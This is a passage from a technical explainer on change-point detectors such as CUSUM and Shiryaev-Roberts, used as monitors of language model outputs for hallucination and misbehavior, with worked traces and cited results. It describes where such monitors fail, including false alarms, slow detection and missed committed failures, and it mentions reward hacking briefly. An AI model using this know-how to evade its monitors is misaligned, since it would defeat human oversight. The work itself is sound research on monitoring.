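For CUSUM, a threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h. A new attempt to reach h begins each time the sum is at zero. On baseline tokens, the likelihood ratio is a fair bet as described above, so each attempt succeeds with probability at most e^−h. It therefore takes at least e^h attempts on average to produce a false alarm, and each attempt uses at least one token. A threshold of ln 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 baseline tokens before a false alarm, while a threshold of 0.8 guarantees only 2.2.

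After the onset, the sum rises by D nats per token on average, so it takes about h/D tokens to reach the threshold. The five bad tokens in the trace add an average of 1.02 nats each, which predicts a delay of 4.6/1.02 ≈ 4.5 tokens, and the alarm comes at the fifth bad token. Raising the threshold by 2.3 nats multiplies the guaranteed run length by ten but adds only 2.3/D tokens to the delay, so lowering the false-alarm rate adds little delay when the evidence per token is strong.

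Weak evidence takes longer to raise an alarm. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at observation 112. At one observation per token, the 60-observation delay would last for half of a 120-token response.

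The simulation also shows how cautious the guarantee is. A threshold of 2 guarantees a run length of only e² ≈ 7.4, but the detector went through 500 observations without a false alarm. It therefore makes sense to measure the run length on clean data. Itkin joins all the hallucination-free responses end to end, runs the detector over them, and divides the number of tokens by the number of alarms.

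### Lorden's bound

Gary Lorden, a Caltech mathematician whose early work on change detection came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proved in 1971 that no detector can do much better than CUSUM. If the average run length is at least γ, then for large γ

worst-case delay ≥ approximately ln γ / D(p₁ ‖ p₀).

The numerator is the evidence needed to keep false alarms that rare, and the denominator is the evidence each token provides. In the probe example, with 0.53 nats per token and a run length of 100, the minimum is 4.6/0.53 ≈ 8.7 tokens. Itkin estimates that the 33 features in that study provide 3.5 nats per token, which gives a minimum of 1.3 tokens. Detectors on real text have been much slower.

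The estimate of 1.3 tokens is probably too low. It assumes that successive tokens are independent, although several features draw on overlapping text, and that each feature follows its own bell curve, unrelated to the others. A second estimate without the bell-curve assumption gave 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens, so the independence assumption is the larger concern.

Lorden defined worst-case delay as the delay under the least favorable moment for the change and the least favorable scores before it, which *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls the "worst-worst-case" delay. For CUSUM, the least favorable history is one that leaves the sum at zero, because any other history leaves it closer to the alarm threshold. The trace has such a history, since token 7 resets the sum just before the onset. (Lorden also counted the token at which the change occurs, which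 would make the delay five tokens instead of four.) Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure that keeps the worst moment but averages over the earlier scores. Veeravalli and Banerjee's *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that the two measures agree for CUSUM, because its worst moment is the first observation, when there are no earlier scores to average over.

Lorden's minimum delay is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. They are not that rare at a run length of 100, and an alarm after one or two tokens gives averages little time to stabilize. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that for every run length, not just in the limit, no detector has a smaller worst-case delay by Lorden's measure than CUSUM. His proof uses a slight variant of the recursion, but Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the variant crosses any positive threshold at the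 same moment as the original. CUSUM is therefore the best choice under the theorem's assumptions, but ln γ / D may still be an inaccurate forecast of its delay.

Those assumptions are independent observations and exact knowledge of both distributions, and language models satisfy neither. The theory can accommodate dependence by using the probability of each score given all the earlier ones:

ℓ_t = ln [p₁(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) / p₀(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})].

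The guarantee of e^h still holds for this version, and the long-run average of ℓ_t replaces D in the delay formula. But this version requires estimating these conditional probabilities, which is hard for text.

In practice, p₁ may also be unknown, because misbehavior can take forms that nobody has recorded. The detector can then consider a family of possible post-change distributions and, after each token, use the one that best fits the recent scores. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe conditions under which this does not increase the leading term of the delay. However, the detector has to keep past scores in memory instead of a single number.

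The classical criteria also assume that the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that these criteria may be unsuitable when a change is short and an alarm after it ends is of little use. Hallucinated passages in Itkin's data last about 11 tokens on average, so a detector with a typical delay of 15 tokens would often raise its alarm after the passage had ended.

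### Shiryaev's rule and the onset rate

CUSUM uses no information about how common onsets are. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the problem in which each token has the same known probability ρ of being the onset, provided the change hasn't already happened. The detector tracks π_t, the probability that the change has occurred by token t. Before reading a token, it allows for a new onset:

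q = π_{t−1} + (1 − π_{t−1})ρ.

It then updates on the token's likelihood ratio, L = p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t):

π_t = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

Raising an alarm when π_t ≥ 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. If that probability is exactly α and the model of the data is correct, no other rule with the same limit has a shorter average delay.

Itkin estimates that about 0.4% of faithful tokens are followed by the start of a hallucination. With ρ = 0.004, the probability that a hallucination has started in the trace is 1.5% at token 7, 5% at token 8, 37% at token 10 and 78% at token 12. CUSUM has raised its alarm by token 12, but a Shiryaev detector with a 99% threshold has not. If later tokens kept adding 1.02 nats each, the Shiryaev alarm would come at token 16.

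The difference arises because the two thresholds control different things. At this rate, the onset comes after 250 tokens on average, so a detector that raises a false alarm every 100 tokens will usually have raised one before then. Shiryaev's threshold prevents this but requires more evidence. The initial odds of an onset are about 1 to 250, so the detector starts roughly 5.5 nats below even odds.

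Time itself also counts as evidence, because an onset becomes likelier as the response goes on. For small α, the average delay is approximately

|ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|),

so the prior adds |ln(1 − ρ)| nats per token. For ρ = 0.004 that is just 0.004 nats, which is negligible next to the probe's 0.53. If the scores contained no information at all, the rule would become a timer and raise its alarm after about 1,150 tokens.

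This formula is also asymptotic, and it leaves out the 5.5 nats because they do not grow as α shrinks. Veeravalli and Banerjee show how much such omissions matter in simulations with ρ = 0.01 and scores that provide 0.5 nats each. At a false-alarm probability of 0.56%, the formula predicts a delay of 10.2 observations, while the simulated delay was 13.9. At a probability of about 6 in a million, the formula predicts 23.7, while the simulated delay was 27.6. Making false alarms about a thousand times less likely therefore reduces the error from 37% to 17% of the predicted delay.

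A wrong onset rate can also make detection worse. Shiryaev's solution uses the same rate ρ at every token, but committed failures of the kind Thoria and colleagues propose would be concentrated early in the response.

When ρ shrinks toward zero, the rule turns into the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which needs no onset rate:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t).

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, R, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. A threshold of 100 on R guarantees an average run length of at least 100, as a threshold of ln 100 does for CUSUM. On the trace, R reaches 142 at token 10, two tokens before CUSUM's alarm. With these thresholds, Shiryaev-Roberts always raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM, because a sum of positive terms is never smaller than its largest term. This applies to false alarms too, so the earlier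 alarm doesn't show that Shiryaev-Roberts is the better detector.

### False alarms per token and per response

The meaning of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on what is being counted. If it means 1% of baseline tokens, and alarms are independent, the probability that a clean 120-token response raises no false alarms is 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30, so about 70% of clean responses would raise at least one. The share may be lower on real text because neighboring scores are correlated, so alarms tend to cluster in the same responses.

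An average run length equal to the length of the response still allows many false alarms. Xie and colleagues note that, at high thresholds, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed, so many false alarms come much sooner than the mean. With an average run length of 120 tokens, about 63% of clean 120-token responses would raise a false alarm.

To keep false alarms to 1% of clean 120-token responses, the rate per token must be about 1 in 12,000. The evidence required rises from ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to ln 12,000 ≈ 9.4 nats, so the minimum delay roughly doubles. With Itkin's estimate of 3.5 nats per token, the delay rises from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens, which hardly matters. For the probe with 0.53 nats per token, it rises from 8.7 to about 18 tokens, which is longer than the average hallucinated passage.

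*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* describes a measure better suited to responses of limited length: the highest probability, over all starting points, of a false alarm within a window of fixed size, given no earlier alarm. If the window is as long as a typical response, this probability is close to the false alarm rate a user would experience. Sadhuka and colleagues go further and control the probability of a false alarm over each complete run, whatever its length. Their 1% limit would therefore be much stricter than a limit of 1% per token, and delays measured under the two limits can be compared only after converting one limit into the other.

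## Locating the onset after an alarm

The alarm time is a poor estimate of the onset because of the detection delay. With the invented probe and a threshold of ln 100, software that deleted everything from the alarm onward would leave about nine bad tokens in place. Subtracting nine from the alarm time wouldn't reliably give the onset, because the delay varies from one response to the next. The software has to estimate the onset separately, from the scores already collected.

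### The last zero

The standard estimate is the position just after CUSUM last stood at zero. When both distributions are known, this is also the maximum-likelihood onset. Suppose the alarm came at token n. If the onset was token k, the log-likelihood of the scores is

[ln p₀(x₁) + … + ln p₀(x_n)] + [ℓ(x_k) + … + ℓ(x_n)].

The first bracket is the same for every k, so the most likely onset is the k with the largest second bracket. The second bracket equals the plain sum of log-likelihood ratios at token n minus the plain sum at token k − 1. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows that this difference is largest when the plain sum at k − 1 is lowest. CUSUM is zero exactly when the plain sum is at its lowest value so far, so the last zero marks that lowest point, and the detector only has to store the position of that zero.

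In the 12-token trace from the discussion of CUSUM, the statistic was last zero at token 7, so the estimated onset was token 8, which was the true onset. Suppose the log-likelihood ratio of token 7 were −0.1 instead of −0.3, with all other ratios unchanged.

| Token | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, original trace | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
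| CUSUM, changed trace | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The alarm still comes at token 12, where the sum passes 4.6. But CUSUM no longer resets at token 7, so its last zero is at token 4 and the estimated onset moves from token 8 to token 5. The two candidates are nearly tied in both traces, which a single best guess doesn't show. In the original trace, an onset at token 8 is e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as likely as one at token 5, and in the changed trace the reverse is true.

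A misplaced zero can also affect the detector. When the post-change distribution is unknown, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) estimates it from the observations since the last reset. In the changed trace, those observations would include three tokens from before the onset.

### Early alarms and misplaced onsets

False localization has two parts. The alarm may come before the onset, in which case every position up to the alarm is wrong. Or the alarm may be correct but the estimated onset misplaced. With T for the alarm and θ for the onset, as before,

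P(false localization) = P(T < θ) + P(T ≥ θ) × P(wrong position | T ≥ θ).

A higher threshold makes an alarm before the onset less likely. Suppose the onset is at token 60 and the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential. The chance of an alarm before the onset is about 45% with an average run length of 100 tokens, and about 6% with an average run length of 1,000. Raising the threshold from ln 100 to ln 1,000 adds about four tokens to the probe's detection delay.

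Reading more tokens after the alarm hardly helps to locate the onset, because only the tokens between two candidate onsets can distinguish them. Onsets at tokens 5 and 8 imply different distributions for tokens 5, 6 and 7, and the same distributions for all other tokens. Tokens 8 to 12 add 5.1 nats of evidence for each onset, and later tokens would also add equally to both.

Waiting for more data after an alarm can change the estimated onset only if CUSUM falls back to zero. If the assumed post-change distribution is correct and the change lasts, the chance that this happens after a correct alarm at threshold h is at most e^−h, by the same fair-bet argument that limits false alarms. Raising the threshold from ln 100 to ln 1,000 would therefore change the estimated onset for at most 1% of correct alarms.

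A better score makes the estimate of the onset more accurate. According to *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Linear and Non-linear Time Series Models* (2017), in long sequences the estimate's error behaves like the position of the highest point of a random walk that runs in both directions from the true change. *Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle for change in the mean* (2010) derives the exact distribution of this error for a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. If the mean rises by one standard deviation (0.5 nats per token), the random walk implies that the estimate is exactly right only about 28% of the time, however long the response is. If it rises by two standard deviations (2 nats per token), the estimate is exactly right about 64% of the time.

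### Confidence sets for known distributions

A single guess of the onset is often wrong, so it makes sense to report a set of candidates. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method for doing this with any detector that can also be run on simulated data.

They first prove that the most natural guarantee is impossible. If the average run length is finite, the detector sometimes raises its alarm before the onset, and a set of positions up to the alarm then can't contain the onset. No such set can contain it with a preset probability for every possible onset. They instead guarantee

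P(θ is in the set | T ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − α,

which applies only to correct detections. With both distributions known, the construction has four steps:

1. For each candidate k up to the alarm, measure the evidence that the onset came earlier. This is the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over any stretch that ends at token k − 1.
2. Measure the evidence that the onset came later. This is the largest sum, with the signs reversed, over any stretch that starts at token k and ends by the alarm.
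3. Simulate baseline sequences and estimate r_k, the probability that the detector reaches token k without having raised an alarm.
4. Keep k if both sums are below ln[2/(α r_k)].

By Ville's inequality, each sum reaches ln(2/α) at the true onset with probability at most α/2. The factor r_k accounts for conditioning on no alarm before the onset. If only half of baseline sequences reach token k without an alarm, the method can allow only half as many errors there.

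For the 12-token trace with α = 0.1, the limit is about 3.0 nats, or 3.1 after allowing for r_k. The CUSUM value at token 10 measures the evidence that the onset came before token 11. This value is 3.3 in the original trace and 3.4 in the changed one, so in both traces the set excludes tokens 11 and 12 and keeps tokens 1 to 10. Because the set contains both 5 and 8, the small change at token 7 no longer matters. But 12 tokens give little information about where the onset is, since seven baseline tokens are too few to rule out an onset at the very start.

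The limit of 2/(α r_k) works for any pair of distributions, so it is conservative. Saha and Ramdas also offer an adaptive limit. For each k, they simulate sequences with an onset at k, run the detector on them, and record how strong the evidence against k becomes by chance. This usually gives smaller sets. When the distributions are only partly known, the method uses generalized likelihood ratios or the least favorable of the plausible distributions.

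Their main simulations use normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 1 at observation 500. The threshold is ln 1,000. The target coverage is 90%, or 92.5% in the middle row, and all the sets reach it.

| What is known | Mean delay | Mean set size, universal limit | Mean set size, adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both distributions | 13.2 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
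| Baseline, and that the new mean is at least 0.75 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Only that the mean starts at 0.25 or less and ends at 0.75 or more | 24.1 | 23.8 | 24.5 |

Even in the easiest case, the set is about 11 tokens long, the average length of a hallucinated passage in Itkin's data. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the adaptive set has about 34 positions, more than a quarter of a 120-token response. In the same test, an older method by Yanhong Wu, built around the last zero, gave sets of about 38 positions that contained the onset only 84% of the time, below the 90% target.

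In the same test, considering only correct detections can exclude many runs. When the onset was at observation 500, the adaptive set contained it in 90% of correct detections but in only 55% of all runs. This implies that the alarm came too early in about 39.5% of runs, and that in about 5.9% the alarm was correct but the set missed the onset. When the onset was at observation 100, the alarm came too early in only about 6% of runs.

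*Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2021) presents a related method that could in principle apply to whole activation vectors. It constructs an interval for the time of a shift in the mean of many measurements and estimates which of them changed. The theory allows measurements taken at the same time to depend on each other but assumes independence across time. Because a faster detector leaves fewer post-change observations, the method lets the user collect a few more after the alarm.

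### Confidence sets from ranks

The likelihood ratios in these methods require some knowledge of the distributions. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) replaces them with ranks. If the onset was token k, all the scores from k to the alarm come from after the change, and they should be in random order. If the onset was later, the stretch begins with baseline scores, and the first scores after the change will tend to rank unusually high.

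To test this, the method starts at token k and compares each new score with the scores since k. For token j, it computes the conformal p-value

p_j = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / (j − k + 1),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new score counts as equal to itself. If the fourth score is the highest so far, for example, its p-value falls between 0.75 and 1. When the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

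The method then bets against that even spread. In the simulations, it starts with $1 and at each token multiplies its money by

1 + λ(p_j − 0.5),

where λ is a number between −1 and 1 that it learns from the earlier p-values. If k is the onset, the bets are fair, so a large fortune is evidence against k. The method rules out k if the fortune ever exceeds 1/(α r_k). The remaining candidates form the lower confidence set.

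A second test works backward from token k − 1 to the first token and checks for signs that the onset came before k. It uses the limit 1/(β r_k) and produces the upper confidence set. The final set contains the candidates that pass both tests. It includes the onset with probability at least 1 − α − β, again provided that the alarm didn't come before the onset. If the detector also uses conformal p-values, its false alarms don't depend on the baseline distribution, so r_k can come from simulations with ordinary random numbers. For other detectors, finding r_k requires a sample of past baseline scores.

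Ranks discard a lot of information. No token can multiply the fortune by more than 1.5, so ruling out a candidate with α = 0.05 takes at least eight tokens. In simulations with a shift of two standard deviations at observation 500 and a threshold of ln 50,000, the sets averaged 8.6 positions, but the mean delay was 43 observations. With a shift of one standard deviation, the sets averaged 26 positions and the mean delay was 67 observations. When both distributions were known, a one-standard-deviation shift gave sets of 9 to 12 positions and a delay of 13, although the threshold was lower in that case.

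The reported set sizes also exclude quick alarms, since the average of 8.6 positions covers only runs with at least 37 observations between the onset and the alarm. With a lower threshold of ln 10,000 and a minimum of 25 such observations, the average was 21 positions. More post-change data seems to help here, unlike when the distributions are known, because the method has to learn from the sequence itself how the scores changed. For an onset at observation 4,500 and a threshold of ln 90,000, the sets averaged 131 positions.

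The results were better on images. A stream of handwritten digits switched from 3s to 7s at image 400, and with scores from a trained image classifier, the 90% set ran from 395 to 400. The lower set can also be useful alone. In a simulated bottling line that switched from white to red wine at bottle 400, it was enough to certify the first 386 bottles as white with 90% confidence. For a language model, the equivalent would be an opening stretch of text that a system could keep.

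### What the assumptions require of text

The universal limit requires independent scores. The adaptive limit allows dependence, but only if researchers can simulate sequences with the same dependence. For model text, they would need to know how each score depends on the earlier ones, both before and after the onset. They could estimate r_k from clean responses, but those responses can't show what the scores would look like with an onset at each candidate position.

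Ignoring dependence between scores makes the confidence sets for the onset too small. In the extreme case where each score appears twice in a row, the method counts the same evidence twice and computes a likelihood ratio of about 20 when the correct value is 4.5. At α = 0.1, this raises the upper bound on the probability of wrongly ruling out the true onset in one direction from 5% to about 22%.

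The rank method allows the text before the onset and the text after it to be dependent, but within each part, shuffling the scores must not change their joint distribution. Scores from overlapping windows of text violate this condition because neighboring scores resemble each other more than distant ones do. A gradual rise in uncertainty, as in the persistent failures that Thoria and colleagues describe, also violates it. The same problem arises across an agent's steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's earlier decisions change the distribution of its later states, so a method calibrated on early steps may not work on later ones.

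One way around this is to compare whole runs instead of tokens or steps. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) assume only that failed runs are exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. In one version, a language model scores each step, and the method keeps the longest opening stretch whose total score, divided by the length of the run, stays below a limit. They use runs with labeled errors to set the limit so that the stretch contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The method needs labeled failures similar to the new ones, and it assumes that the run has already failed, so there is no alarm to condition on.

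The resulting sets can be very wide. On Who&When, a collection of 184 agent failures with human labels, the best method that returned an unbroken stretch removed only 31% of the steps at 80% coverage. Even when the sets are smaller, the scores may contribute little. On grade-school math problems, the sets were small mainly because most errors came early. A judge that was barely better than chance at finding mistakes removed 64% of the steps for one agent system and 71% for the other, while a far more accurate fine-tuned judge removed 65% and 63%.

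### Measuring localization

Exact match is the strictest measure of success, and benchmarks for finding the first wrong reasoning step usually use a version of it. It treats an estimate one token away the same as one 50 tokens away. Accepting any estimate within k positions of the onset is more forgiving, while mean distance counts large errors more heavily. These measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose method A finds the exact onset in six of ten responses and misses by 50 tokens in the other four, while method B is always two tokens late. Method A has the better exact-match score but the larger mean distance.

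| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60% | 0% |
| Match within 3 tokens | 60% | 100% |
| Mean distance | 20 tokens | 2 tokens |

Method B is better for removing a false passage, since shifting its estimates by a fixed two tokens would make them exact. Method A might be better for research on what triggers an error, if someone can check its estimates and discard the bad ones.

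The tolerance has to suit the length of the response. A random guess usually has about a 6% chance of landing within three tokens of the onset in a 120-token response, but a 43% chance of landing within one sentence of an onset in the middle of a seven-sentence response.

Coverage has to be judged together with the size of the confidence set, because a set that includes the whole response always contains the onset. Feng and colleagues therefore report coverage with the removal rate, the average share of steps outside the set. All of these measures also need a rule for handling runs with early alarms or missed onsets. Leaving out those runs would have made the set that contained the onset in 55% of runs look 90% reliable.

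If the estimated onset is too early, an agent that restarts there repeats some good work, but if it is too late, the mistake remains. Feng and colleagues restarted failed math runs either at the first step of the confidence set or at the single most suspicious step. Restarting at the first step of the set succeeded slightly more often, 68% compared with 67% when errors were concentrated in the middle and 75% compared with 71% when they came late, but these differences were within one standard deviation.

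## Telling misbehavior from ordinary changes in a response

A change point detector reacts to any lasting shift in the scores, whatever caused it. This is the main objection to using one as a monitor, because good responses often shift too, such as from planning to calculation, from prose to code, or from doubt to confidence.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how regular these shifts are. The researchers collected 15 models' responses to 100 Omni-MATH problems and had GPT-5 assign each of the 410,991 sentences to one of eight activities. (GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set.) DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spent 36% of its tokens on calculation, 31% on analysis, 10% on checking and 9% on exploring possible approaches. In reasoning models generally, analysis and planning decline after the opening, calculation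 peaks in the middle, and checking increases toward the end. Exploration contains many words like "maybe" and "suspect", while calculation consists largely of variable names and numbers.

Ordinary changes in a response can easily cause false alarms. The invented probe's score exceeds 0.5 on 4% of baseline tokens and 36% of tokens after the onset, so CUSUM tends to rise whenever more than about 16% of tokens have high scores. If 20% of tokens in ordinary exploration have high scores, each token adds 0.115 nats on average. Forty tokens of exploration would then add at least 4.6 nats on average, enough for an alarm at a threshold of ln 100. The guaranteed run length of 100 tokens doesn't apply, because it assumes that every token before the onset follows the baseline distribution.

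Real scores contain many ordinary changes. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate 16 chains of thought for each of 500 math problems, and measured the model's confidence at every token. At words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", confidence fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average on competition problems, and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains. Correct chains contained 5.8 such words per thousand tokens and incorrect ones 6.7, so even a correct chain of 2,000 tokens would have about a dozen dips.

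### Using CUSUM to detect confidence

In one application, the detector is meant to find an ordinary change. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use CUSUM to detect when a model has become confident in its answer, so that software can stop the reasoning early. Every 128 tokens, the software prompts the model for a final answer and computes the average entropy over that answer's tokens, which is high while the model is undecided. The detector treats this undecided phase as the baseline and raises an alarm when the entropy drops and stays low. Xu and colleagues estimated the entropy distributions for both phases from 100 reasoning chains on other problems.

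Xu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using competition math problems (AIME24 and AIME25) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Accuracy averaged 63.1% with early stopping and 64.3% when the models finished their reasoning. They report that the method used 11.1% fewer tokens, but the averages in their results table imply about 10%. Two simpler stopping rules saved slightly fewer tokens and had accuracies of 59.8% and 58.7%.

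CUSUM's advantage over the simpler rules seems to come from accumulating evidence. In a breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME25, 63% of chains returned to uncertainty after their first sign of confidence. In those chains, stopping at a single confident answer reduced accuracy from 55.6% to 41.0%, while CUSUM reduced it only to 54.1%. The size of this gap is doubtful because the breakdown implies an overall accuracy of about 62% without early stopping, while the main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark.

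The frequent returns to uncertainty also fit poorly with the claim that reasoning switches abruptly from one phase to the other. Xu and colleagues illustrate that claim by aligning chains at their steepest drop in entropy and averaging them, which may make the change look more sudden than it is in a typical chain.

CUSUM also detects confidence in wrong answers, which matters for a misbehavior monitor. Among chains that settled on a wrong answer, early stopping reduced the average length from 19,210 tokens to 15,285. An entropy drop therefore shows that the model has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is correct. In the committed failures that Thoria and colleagues describe, growing confidence may be part of the problem. A monitor would miss these failures if it took the drop as a sign that the response was sound, but treating the drop as misbehavior would interrupt many sound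 responses.

### Sudden shifts in the next-token distribution

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for signs that a model has lost the thread. At each token, they compute

I_t = D_t + H_t,

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution and D_t is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between that distribution and the previous one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they have no tokens in common. The highest value of I_t in a response is its instability strength.

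Instability strength predicted wrong answers moderately well. Across six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.71 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on HotpotQA. But almost all of its predictive power came from entropy. For the smallest Llama model on 300 GSM8K problems, the AUC was 0.657 with the combined score, 0.650 with peak entropy alone, and 0.511, close to chance, with peak divergence alone.

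It makes sense that the divergence contributes so little, since the next-token distribution can change a great deal when nothing has gone wrong. In the textbook's example, the most likely token after "So long and thanks for" is "all", and the most likely token after "all" is "the". Chen and colleagues find that peak divergence is nearly the same in every response, and suggest that keeping only the 50 most likely tokens may contribute to this. They also tried change point detectors. One based on the size of each step fired often, while CUSUM fired rarely, and the resulting labels predicted failure less well than instability strength did.

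The timing of the peak seems to matter more. In 100 responses from the same Llama model, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the response, 35% when it peaked in the second quarter, and 14% when it peaked in the second half. The last figure is based on only 14 responses, two of which were correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has time to recover from early instability but not from late instability. When they considered only the first 50 tokens, the accuracies were 54%, 47% and 28%. This version is more useful for monitoring, because a peak's relative position in the whole response is unknown until the response ends.

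The relationship reversed on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where higher instability was associated with correct answers. The model got only about eight of 300 questions right, so this is weak evidence of a general reversal.

### Training the score on labeled misbehavior

The most direct remedy is to train the score on examples of misbehavior and of intended behavior. If a switch to code is equally common in both, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. A word such as "Wait" causes a large drop in confidence, but going by the frequencies of such words in incorrect and correct chains, each one adds only ln(6.7/5.8) ≈ 0.14 nats of evidence that the chain is incorrect. It would take about 32 of them to reach a threshold of ln 100.

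Itkin tests a trained score under fairly realistic conditions, because the clean responses used to measure false alarms include ordinary changes of topic and style. At one false alarm per 100 clean tokens, the trained detectors still missed most hallucinations. Training can make a score less sensitive to ordinary changes, but it can't help detect a hallucination if the features contain no evidence of it.

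The method needs labels marking where the misbehavior is, and clean examples covering the ordinary changes the monitor will encounter. A score trained only on prose may shift at the first block of code. A detector trained on one model's reasoning may also fail on another's.

A classifier trained on labels for whole responses can also learn a harmless property that happens to accompany failure, such as length. Mallappa tested a popular confidence score, the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. It ranked correct chains above incorrect ones for the same problem with an AUC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school problems. Ranking shorter chains higher gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was at chance on both sets, so it had mostly measured length. A trained score could learn the same shortcut unless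 the clean and bad examples have similar lengths.

### Comparing with reference runs

If a model's confidence falls when the calculation begins in every attempt at a problem, the fall is probably not a sign of misbehavior. A detector could therefore take its baseline from other attempts at the same problem. This controls for the problem's difficulty, which a baseline from unrelated responses doesn't.

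Mallappa tried a version of this, estimating the mean and standard deviation of token confidence from four completed chains per problem and using CUSUM to monitor the other 12 for a lasting drop. The software stopped any chain that triggered an alarm and took a majority vote among the rest. This was no better than sampling fewer chains. On competition problems, with 70% of the tokens needed to run all 16 chains, CUSUM was 89.4% accurate and sampling fewer chains was 90.8% accurate. On grade-school problems, the accuracies of all the methods except a fixed length limit were within 0.6 points of each other when they used 40% to 70% of the tokens.

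This is a fair test of whether CUSUM saves compute, but only a partial test of matched references. The baseline used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole chain, so it matched the problem but not the stage of the solution. Matching stages is harder because one run may start calculating at token 200 and another at token 900. Li and colleagues rescaled responses from 0% to 100% complete, but that requires knowing where each response ends, so a live monitor would have to identify the stage from the text so far.

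Reference runs can also be wrong. In Mallappa's data, about 21% of chains for the competition problems gave a wrong answer or reached the token limit. These errors may not cancel out, because a model with a committed failure can repeat the same wrong answer across runs, as Thoria and colleagues point out. If every reference run contains the mistake, it becomes part of the baseline. For reward hacking, someone would first have to identify honest attempts to use as references.

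Another option is to take the baseline from earlier in the same response and update it as the model writes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes the general tradeoff: fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while moving baselines adjust to harmful changes that are slow enough and so miss them.

### Conditioning on the preceding text

A third approach is to check whether a score is unusual given what came before it. Xie proposes this for streams of queries to a deployed model. The detector tests for a change in the conditional distribution of a score given the earlier interactions, so a rise expected from those interactions doesn't count as a change. Xie formulates the method but reports no experiments. The same idea could be applied to the tokens of a single response.

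Suppose the detector receives as input whether the model is calculating or exploring. The hypothetical probe gives high scores to 4% of ordinary tokens during calculation and 20% during exploration. After misbehavior begins, it gives high scores to 36% of tokens in either mode.

| | Calculation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a high score | 2.20 nats | 0.59 nats |
| Evidence from a low score | −0.41 nats | −0.22 nats |
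| Average per token before the onset | −0.30 nats | −0.06 nats |
| Average per token after the onset | 0.53 nats | 0.07 nats |
| Approximate delay at a threshold of ln 100 | 9 tokens | 67 tokens |

Ordinary exploration now lowers the sum instead of raising it, which prevents the false alarms. But detecting misbehavior during exploration takes more than seven times as long, because high scores are common there even without misbehavior.

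Estimating how the scores behave after the onset in each context would require many labeled examples of misbehavior. Conditioning on all the preceding text could also hide misbehavior, because that text soon includes the misbehavior itself. Once a model has invented a court case, further details about the case may be predictable from what it has already written. The score might then be unusual only where the case first appears, leaving no lasting change for CUSUM to detect. It may therefore be better to condition on the stage of the solution or the type of text than on every earlier word.

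### Correlated scores

Even within one stage of a response, neighboring scores tend to resemble each other. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the mean from 0 to 1 adds x − 0.5 nats to its sum for each score x. After an ordinary fluctuation produces a score of 2, the next scores average 0 if the scores are independent. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, the next three average 1.8, 1.62 and 1.46. The table shows the sum when the later scores equal these averages.

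| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, independent scores | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
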